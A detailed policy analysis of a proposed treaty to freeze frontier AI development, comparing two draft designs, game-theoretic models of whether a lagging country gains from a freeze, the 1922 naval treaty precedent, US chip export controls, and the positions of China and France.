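The practical objection is that nobody would carry out the threat against China. An American president who bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would risk the cities the treaty is supposed to protect. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite in the commentary support this objection. They include the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, another example, faced sanctions and kept its nuclear programme.

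The commentary on Article XII gives a general reply that does not discuss nuclear-armed violators separately. Scher and colleagues think leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use force, because a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If so, even a strike that risked war could make sense. They want the treaty to state the threat so that nobody misjudges it, and so that it deters a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to be useful.

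This reply is strongest if Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they would then have little wish to build it, and force would be least necessary. The harder case is when American leaders believe this and Chinese leaders do not. The United States would then have to risk nuclear war over a danger that China considers exaggerated, and China could reasonably expect the United States to hold back. China would face the same problem if the United States violated the treaty.

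Scher and colleagues also see an advantage in keeping chips in declared facilities, where they are easier to watch and disable. But Chinese generals might see the register of those facilities as a list of targets.

The commentary mentions some less violent options that the articles omit to keep deterrence minimal. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's declared clusters. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission. Either would be a more believable threat than an air strike because it wouldn't require killing anyone. But neither would affect undeclared chips, and each government would have to accept that its rival could switch off its AI during an unrelated crisis.

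Without such devices, sanctions and cyber sabotage are the strongest measures the United States could plausibly take against China, and they might only slow a determined project. By Finke's reasoning, concern for its reputation would also restrain China less if countries with and without advanced AI no longer gained much from trading with each other. If China broke out of the treaty, the most likely serious response would be for American companies to resume development. The draft acknowledges that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project abroad against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

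### Leaving the treaty and lifting the limits

Article XV lets members withdraw after extraordinary events, as treaties usually do. A withdrawing member must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them permanently inoperable. Even after leaving, it could face the use of force if it starts building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond anything they could readily find in past treaties. China would be unlikely to dismantle its chip industry in order to leave, so joining would be nearly permanent.

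Finke thinks that governments want a plausible way to leave a treaty because their views on AI may change quickly, and that they are more likely to violate a treaty without one. His own proposal is much looser.

| | The draft by Scher and colleagues | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Conditions for lifting the limits | Left open, with suggestions | A new organisation proposes them during the five years |
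| If the main parties can't agree | The limits stay | The limits end |
| Notice of withdrawal | Twelve months | Four months |

Finke set the four months in his withdrawal clause to match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, in case an outsider with enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit starts building one. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows twelve months. He assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent such projects. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would recommend having no withdrawal clause.

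The two proposals also differ on when development should resume. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a research field with years of success in making AI safe, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a single project under worldwide monitoring. Finke would have the new organisation write conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then raise the compute cap in steps. He considered using an absence of AI accidents as the test but found it weak, since a period without accidents during a freeze may be little evidence about the models that would follow.

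Under the draft, the United States or China could veto any higher limit indefinitely, so the freeze would continue if the parties disagreed. Finke's version would let a government that wants to end the freeze refuse to extend it and wait for it to expire. A follower such as China would probably find his version easier to sign, but it would also give every developer an end date to prepare for.

Governments could accept the draft in stages. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as concern grows. The chip rules could also be phased in, with ten days to declare data centres above 100,000 H100s and another thirty for those above 10,000. A staged approach is closer to how arms control has usually developed, but chips would keep spreading and models would keep improving during the early stages.

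### What France would give up and receive

France would have to declare its clusters, hold its companies to the cap and admit American and Chinese inspectors to their data centres. The draft's definition of a covered cluster includes every supercomputer, so France would also have to open those on which it simulates its nuclear weapons, which matter more to it than Mistral's sites. Article VII allows lighter access for sensitive facilities, but inspectors would still need to satisfy themselves that nobody was training AI there.

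In return, France could keep its AI chips, buy more from other members and continue running existing models. Scher and colleagues also list security and access to AI infrastructure as possible benefits, but don't specify how much of either. The council's members would fund the regular budget. If France stayed out of the treaty, it would have trouble buying chips from any member and might face sanctions. It could also lose access to foreign models and rented computing power if members tightened the rules.

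This bargain might be economically acceptable to a country without a leading AI industry. Politically, it resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France rejected in 1968 as discriminatory. The draft would give two powers a veto over French training runs but give France no vote on theirs.

A seat on the council would answer much of this objection, and the draft allows for one. But Britain and Russia would then want seats too, and under the consensus rule each new member could block an inspection of itself.

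## Whether a country that is behind gains from a freeze

Even with a vote on the council, France would have to stop developing frontier AI while American companies were ahead, and so would China. According to the lock-in objection, a follower should refuse such a deal. The objection has four premises:

1. A freeze preserves the leader's advantage.
2. That advantage gives the leader military or economic power over the countries behind it.
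3. Without a freeze, the follower has a real chance of catching up.
4. That chance is worth more to the follower than anything a freeze offers, including a lower risk of catastrophe.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that Beijing will treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which Beijing associates with the decline of the Soviet Union.

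The first premise is true but incomplete, because a freeze also stops the leader from getting further ahead. The third and fourth depend on what the follower believes about its chances and about the dangers of AI.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a state values winning the race at 100, a freeze at 50 and a catastrophe at 0. If it races, it expects to win with probability *p*, and it values losing at *L*. The probability that the race ends in catastrophe is *c*. Racing is then worth

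(1 − *c*)(100*p* + (1 − *p*)*L*),

and the state prefers a freeze whenever this is less than 50. The numbers are only an illustration.

| State | *p* | *L* | Value of racing if *c* = 0 | When it prefers a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.8 | 20 | 84 | If *c* exceeds about 40% |
| Pessimistic follower | 0.2 | 20 | 36 | At any *c* |
| Optimistic follower | 0.45 | 40 | 67 | If *c* exceeds about 25% |

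The pessimistic follower would sign even if it thought AI was perfectly safe, because it expects to lose and a freeze is better than losing. If *L* is 20, a state needs at least a 37.5 per cent chance of winning for even a safe race to be worth as much as the freeze. The lock-in objection is much stronger for the optimistic follower, which thinks it has a nearly even chance of winning and would find losing tolerable. But the leader and the optimistic follower can't both be right, since the chances of winning they give themselves add up to 125 per cent.

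The risk of cheating makes a freeze less attractive. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* objects that a freeze asks each party to give up an advantage on faith that its rivals are doing the same. Suppose the rival secretly cheats with probability *q*, which leaves the state with *L*. If *c* is 0, the freeze is worth 50 − 30*q* to the pessimistic follower, so it signs if *q* is below about 47 per cent. It loses fairly little by being cheated because it expects to lose the race anyway. The leader signs only if *q* is below 20 per cent, even if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent both in an open race and in a rival's secret project.

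The model's most questionable assumption is that a freeze is worth the same to both sides. According to the lock-in objection, it is worth more to the leader. If it is worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the pessimistic follower, the follower races unless *c* exceeds about 17 per cent, which is consistent with the objection. But the leader's threshold also falls, from 40 per cent to 17. Both would therefore sign at a much lower level of risk than if the freeze treated them equally, so some lock-in may be needed to get the leader to sign.

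This works only if the two sides roughly agree on who is winning. If the follower is optimistic, a division of the same 100 points can satisfy both sides only if *c* exceeds about 34 per cent.

France differs because its chance of winning is close to zero. Racing is then worth about (1 − *c*)*L*, which depends mostly on *L*, how France would fare if someone else won. If it expected to be at the winner's mercy, it would want a freeze. If it expected an American victory and a share of the benefits, *L* might be 70, and it would prefer the race unless *c* exceeded about 29 per cent. Good relations with Washington could therefore make France less interested in a freeze. France also can't stop the race by itself, and if the others froze, it might prefer to free-ride.

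The model treats each government as a single person who cares only about the outcome. It leaves out domestic politics, national status, the cost of racing, and partial limits that would let a state stop one kind of work and continue another.

### Published models of the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause than the leader. In its model, a pause makes superintelligence safer to build but doesn't end the contest. If both states pause, each keeps its original chance of eventually winning. The leader therefore gives up little by pausing, while the follower gives up its chance to gain ground by cutting corners on safety.

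They assume that a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that a winner who paused has none. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and call the cost of a catastrophe *C*. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))(1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both pause, *W* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better winning is than losing, and *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. If the leader has *P* = 0.8 and the follower has *P* = 0.2, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the leader joins a pause if *C* is at least 0.04. The follower joins only if *C* is at least 3.1, meaning it considers a catastrophe about three times as bad as victory is good. If *C* were 2, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower would race regardless, so both would race. If winning matters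 less, with *W* = 0.7, the follower's threshold falls to 1.9.

The lock-in objection depends heavily on what the follower expects to happen after the freeze. The invented example fits a follower that expects the freeze to be permanent, or development to resume on equal terms. If the follower expects the leader to resume in five years, still ahead, the model by Roussel and colleagues fits better and the objection is much stronger.

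Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since November 2023. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a government can fund a safety institute without believing that a catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory is good. The US president's rejection of international regulation in November 2026 is evidence against that conclusion.

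*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) questions whether a race is worth entering. A state that wants to win must avoid a war with rivals who fear its success, keep control of the superintelligence it builds, and then prevent a dangerous concentration of power. If war and loss of control each had a 15 per cent chance, *c* in the invented example would be about 28 per cent, enough for the optimistic follower to prefer a freeze. But the argument is aimed at people who already think superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so a government that regards frontier AI as an ordinary, if valuable, industry has no reason to accept it.

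Winning may also be worth less than it appears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win first and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. His plan seems to assume that China wouldn't start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. If winning were worth only 75 to the leader instead of 100, it would prefer a freeze once *c* passed about 22 per cent.

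*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of how long a freeze could last, models a follower that is six months behind the leader and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. By this reasoning, China might need longer to catch up than the roughly seven months it is now behind.

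In his main example, a country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a successful secret advance. A country caught cheating in time gets only 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than the payoff from the pause.

Deterrence becomes harder over time because both countries continue to acquire chips during the pause. If their computing power doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to under six over two years. Inspectors then have to find a secret project faster, which costs more. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost for about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to about 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. A treaty that also stopped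 countries from adding chips would slow the fall in catch-up time.

Gan's model also gives the lock-in objection some support. In it, a pause preserves each country's expected share of control over the future, which is half each in the main example. If the leader expects 60 per cent, the agreement is sustainable for only about three months, because the follower gains less by complying and more by cheating. The leader might therefore sign a very unequal freeze that then collapses. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact duration. For monitoring, he counts only the money spent, not the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's data centres.

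Neither Gan nor Roussel and colleagues include a middle power. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states able to build superintelligence would leave less room for a pause. They base this on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competitors neglect safety to get ahead. This would apply to France only if it could become a serious competitor.

### Battleships in 1922

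The great powers tried something close to a freeze after the First World War. The United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three scrap the battleships they were building, start no new ones for ten years and fix their battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

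The United States was the country best able to win the battleship race. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) explains that it could afford to continue, while Japan and Britain could not. In the invented model, a leader that fears no catastrophe would have kept building. But battleships were expensive, the navy was the largest single item in the American budget, and voters wanted to spend less. This motive to stop is weaker for AI, because frontier models bring in revenue and battleships did not.

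Japan reasoned much like the pessimistic follower. Its navy calculated that it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, but Hughes offered 60. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, overruled his protesting officers to protect Japan's finances and its relations with the United States. In return he got a ban on further fortifying many Pacific islands, which would make it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku later defending the ratio as "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

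France objected more loudly. Its delegates had expected to rank with Japan, and in December they claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each. The Spectator (1921) was unsure whether they meant it. Hughes answered the lock-in objection in a letter to the French prime minister, Aristide Briand (Papers Past, *A Frank Statement*). Without a treaty, he wrote, the American and British fleets would soon be more than six times the size of the French one, and France could not prevent it. Under the treaty, they would be three times its size. The same 40 per cent cut as the others would have left France with 102,000 tons instead of the 175,000 it was offered.

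Briand accepted the limit on battleships but refused similar cuts to cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines, which he called defensive. The French cabinet then insisted on at least 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other smaller warships, figures also found in Papers Past. Britain replied that it would build as many of these ships as it wanted, and Italy and Japan followed, according to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand. The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit submarines.

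The French felt humiliated, above all by equality with Italy. But Engvig argues in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* that they achieved their main aim. France had little money for battleships, so it accepted a low limit on them, and it kept its freedom to build the cruisers and submarines it wanted to protect its routes to North Africa. France today might similarly accept a cap on AI training runs too large for its own companies, but refuse limits on smaller models or on research.

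That freedom was worth less than France had hoped. France completed only seven of the 21 large cruisers its navy requested, mainly because it lacked money and shipyard capacity. The wider effect was to shift competition from battleships to cruisers. A compute cap without limits on research could similarly shift competition towards better algorithms.

### Why the limits did not last

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the five powers to limit their smaller warships as well. *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State* contains the note in which France declined. France objected that the plan preserved the existing situation without regard to what each country needed for its security, and that five powers would be deciding a matter that concerned every navy. It wanted each country to have a total tonnage that it could divide among types of ship as it chose. The equivalent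 for AI would be a national allowance of computation instead of a cap on each training run.

The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France signed it but did not ratify it. The treaty allowed Japan nearly 70 per cent of the American tonnage in these ships overall, with equality in submarines but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers still thought these terms were a betrayal, and they were also angry that the civilian government had overruled the naval staff. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds.

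Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, which made a conflict with the United States more likely. Opponents of the naval treaties took over the navy's leadership and demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain, which both countries refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, which ended the Washington treaty for everyone at the end of 1936.

Japan's chances in a naval race had hardly improved since 1921, because American industry was still far larger. But different people now made the decision, and they cared more about equal status. A freeze that suits China's present leaders could fail in the same way under their successors. The notice period also gave Japan time to prepare. Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and construction began in 1937.

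## Chips and model access as leverage over China and France

Other governments could threaten to withhold chips and AI models from China and France, or offer them as a side payment for joining a treaty. China can't yet make enough advanced chips, and France makes none and relies on American companies for the best models. By contrast, Japan could leave the naval treaties because it could build its own battleships.

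### Who controls the supply of AI chips

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in the United States, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of the advanced machines, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

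| Step | Main suppliers | Location | China's main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | None of comparable quality |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | CXMT |

The United States has influence over every step because it requires a licence for many foreign goods made with American technology. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended these licence rules to more chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

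China has its own leverage over the chip supply chain. It produces 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It responded to the December 2024 controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

### American controls from 2022 to November 2026

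The United States first imposed broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023 Chinese companies have also needed a licence for chips they buy through subsidiaries abroad, a rule the bureau restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

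In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and capped chip exports to most of the world. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), one aim was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The Trump administration declined to enforce the caps.

President Trump then loosened the controls on China. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed, printed in the Federal Register (2026), limited shipments of each product to half the quantity sold for use in the United States. It also required independent testing of every shipment and checks on who would use the chips.

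Deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to China were still negligible in July 2026, although Washington had licensed more buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The main obstacle was now on the Chinese side. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

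By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them.

By then Washington was tightening the rules again. On 16 November, the government released a rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. It took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The government's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

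Suppliers now need a licence to equip a data centre outside the United States if it gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running efficiently, these would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in five to six weeks. The American rule is therefore looser than the draft treaty, and Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power abroad for a run at the treaty's cap.

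The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, to stop resale to China. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Chinese chip production differ mainly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and it is of little use for AI until it is packaged with fast memory.

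China lacks memory for its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). The stock of H200s in Hong Kong, which are better chips than the 910C, was as large as Huawei's planned 910C output for the whole year.

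SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes, and takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three at TSMC, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI expects the chips' weaker performance to become the main constraint as Chinese memory production grows, and expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

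China has had more computing power than these figures suggest, because its companies also smuggle in chips and rent computing power abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent. If the United States enforces the rule well, China will lose much of this supply long before its own factories can replace it.

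### Trading chips for restraint

The case for using chips as leverage is that China needs them and can't get enough elsewhere. Prices support this. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Hong Kong holds about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips for China*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. The paper uses this figure to argue against selling the chips, but the figure also shows how much the United States could offer.

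Washington and Beijing already bargain over export controls. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Washington suspended a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, after China suspended new limits on rare earths. The Business Times describes a wider tacit understanding in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals.

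But China received these concessions in return for minerals, and it accepted no limit on its own AI. A government can restart mineral exports within weeks and stop them again if the other side cheats. Giving up frontier AI would be a much bigger sacrifice for China and harder to reverse, so its willingness to trade minerals is only weak evidence that it would accept a freeze in exchange for chips.

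Beijing's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence against chips as leverage. The United States offered China better chips than Huawei makes, and Beijing kept most of them out to protect demand for domestic ones. Chinese AI developers clearly want Nvidia's chips, but their government seems to care more about not needing them. Beijing might value chipmaking machines more than chips. But ASML's best machines would help China end its dependence, so by allowing their sale the United States would give up its future leverage all at once.

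Opponents argue that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said its share had dropped to zero. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). SMIC's shares rose as much as 9 per cent the day after the November rule came out. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority is to free itself from American technology within two to three years, and that this timeline has accelerated.

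Controls may well have made China more determined, but they also deny it the machines and memory it needs to succeed. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, a market study, finds that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply keeps widening. China had already been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022. The controls have probably increased its investment and reduced what it gets for the money, and on Epoch AI's numbers the reduction is still the larger effect.

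The effect on trust is harder to measure, but so far the controls have not stopped China from talking about AI. China's Foreign Ministry said the November rule ran counter to the consensus between the two governments, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet the summit went ahead, and on 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Beijing called for cooperation on AI safety in its account of the meeting and didn't mention chips.

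Washington's policy changes may make an American promise less credible. In under two years it announced worldwide caps and dropped them, opened sales of the H200 chip, and then restricted rented computing. The administration is also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Before stopping a frontier project in return for chips, China would need to believe that the next administration, or another faction gaining influence in this one, would keep delivering them.

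China also has reason to doubt that its restraint would end the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy to push China back as far as possible while the United States races towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. If that is their purpose, Washington would not lift them unless it stopped trying to win the race. The United States holds most of the leverage, so it can help a treaty only if Washington wants one.

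### Why the leverage shrinks

A fixed offer of chips would quickly lose value to China if its own output grew fast. In an invented example, China makes chips with 1 unit of computing power this year and doubles its output every year, while the United States offers 9 units a year. Accepting the offer now would give China 10 units this year, ten times its own output, a level it would otherwise take 3.3 years to reach.

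| Years from now | China's own output | Output plus the offer | Years of growth the offer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the third column to the second. If the United States also doubled its offer every year, the offer would always save 3.3 years. The leverage therefore shrinks only if Chinese production grows faster than the American offer. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, if it has only Chinese memory, will be at about 1 per cent of Nvidia through 2028, which suggests that American leverage could last for several more years. But a treaty that limits chip stocks would prevent the offer from growing indefinitely, and China could then wait for its own factories to catch up.

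Chips are also an awkward reward for restraint because a buyer can use them to break the treaty. In Gan's model of a pause, a growing stock of chips makes cheating harder to catch in time. Sending the chips in instalments, and only to data centres with inspectors, would reduce the danger. So would renting out computing power in American data centres, which the November rule still allows, because the owner can end the rental after a violation. China would probably value rented computing power much less than its own chips for the same reason.

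### France depends on its allies

In December 2026, at the Adopt AI conference in Paris, President Macron said that France still depended on Taiwan and the United States for semiconductors. It was "very difficult to move forward without TSMC and Nvidia", according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). He wants to secure long-term contracts, persuade the leading firms to build in France, and support European companies such as STMicroelectronics and the chip designer SiPearl.

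He also counts France among the very few countries outside the United States and China with a frontier model. Mistral's computing plans suggest that the company is far behind the leaders. In May it said it would have 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030, some of which it would rent to other AI developers, according to Reuters' *Mistral rejects Pope Leo criticism of AI military use* (2026). The fastest plan Finke cites would build 1 gigawatt at a single site in twelve months.

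Mistral would still have far more computing power than the draft treaty would let it use for training. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 200 megawatts could run about 140,000 of them. Those chips would reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about five hours. A French government that had supported this expansion would have to tell Mistral to use nearly all of its computing power to run existing models.

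France's best counter-leverage seems to be its connection to the Dutch company ASML, which has bought a stake in Mistral. Macron praised the deal as a product of the French-Dutch partnership. TSMC can't expand its most advanced production without ASML's machines, so a threat to withhold them would worry Washington as well as Taipei. But while the stake gives ASML an interest in Mistral's success, it doesn't give France a say over where ASML sells its machines. The Dutch government licenses those exports, already under American pressure, and bills in the US Senate would compel the Netherlands to match American restrictions on China. Cutting off TSMC would also hurt Europe, because TSMC makes its AI chips. The stake is more useful as a reason for the Netherlands to take France's side in negotiations than as a threat.

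### The cut-off of June 2026

France also depends on American models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop giving non-Americans access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The cut-off was unilateral and came without notice, according to a note by an official French advisory body (Conseil de l’IA et du numérique's *Dependance Day ?* (2026)).

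Economy minister Roland Lescure confirmed the main point in the National Assembly, though he mentioned only Mythos. He was answering the deputy Xavier Albertini, whose question the Assembly published as *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (2026). Lescure said that even Anthropic's foreign employees could no longer use the model, and he expected Washington to adjust the decision within days. Both documents date from June, so they don't establish how long the restriction lasted.

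Albertini told the Assembly that AI was no longer a market but a weapon. Lescure answered that France would invest more in French and European AI, and that the domestic intelligence service was replacing software from the American company Palantir with a French product. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique called the cut-off a long-feared "kill switch" and said that France and Europe must build their own capacity for frontier research. It also thought the cut-off was meant to stop Chinese developers from training cheaper models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation.

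The Conseil was also suspicious of the safety argument, writing that talk of catastrophic risk lets a few companies justify keeping the most advanced technology, and the income from it, to themselves. French officials who share this view would look for the same motive behind a treaty that stopped Mistral and left American companies ahead.

### Guaranteed access as a side payment

The cut-off may nevertheless have made France easier to persuade, because it made relying on American goodwill look riskier. In the earlier invented model, a France that valued an American victory at 70 preferred a freeze worth 50 only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 29 per cent. If the cut-off lowered the value of an American victory to 60, that threshold would fall to about 17 per cent. If guaranteed access to the best models then raised the value of the freeze to 60, France would prefer the freeze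 at any risk of catastrophe above zero.

Model access has several advantages over chips as an inducement to sign. American companies could provide it almost at once, and serving another customer costs little compared with building a model. A customer that uses a model over the internet can't easily turn it into a frontier project, although it could still train its own model on the outputs (distillation). A freeze would also make access more valuable, because no newer model would replace the one France had been promised. Access would be worth less to China, which is only months behind, and American companies would worry more about distillation there.

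France would want a better guarantee than it had in June. The treaty could list the only grounds for suspending access, such as a proven violation, and require months of notice. But an American president could cite national security to ignore the list, and France would have no quick remedy. The Conseil thinks running the models in French data centres would help in negotiations but wouldn't prevent a cut-off. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that Trump has recently talked about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad.

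The firmest guarantee of access would be a copy of each model on computers that France controls. The US government couldn't switch it off, but France could train it further, or a spy could steal it. Inspectors would have to guard the copies and check that any further training stayed below the treaty's limit. American companies would be handing over their most valuable product and would want to be paid for it.

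## China's record on AI agreements and its talks with the United States

China has endorsed several international texts on AI, but none is legally binding or limits how capable a model Chinese developers may build. China doesn't seem to have proposed a freeze or a compute cap either. It has called for an international body to govern AI, warned that humans could lose control of the technology, and reopened talks with the United States in 2026.

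### What China has signed, refused and proposed

| Text | China's position | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague (February 2023) | Joined | Use military AI responsibly and keep discussing it |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Its own proposal | Discuss an international AI institution within the United Nations |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Joined | Cooperate on understanding the risks of frontier AI |
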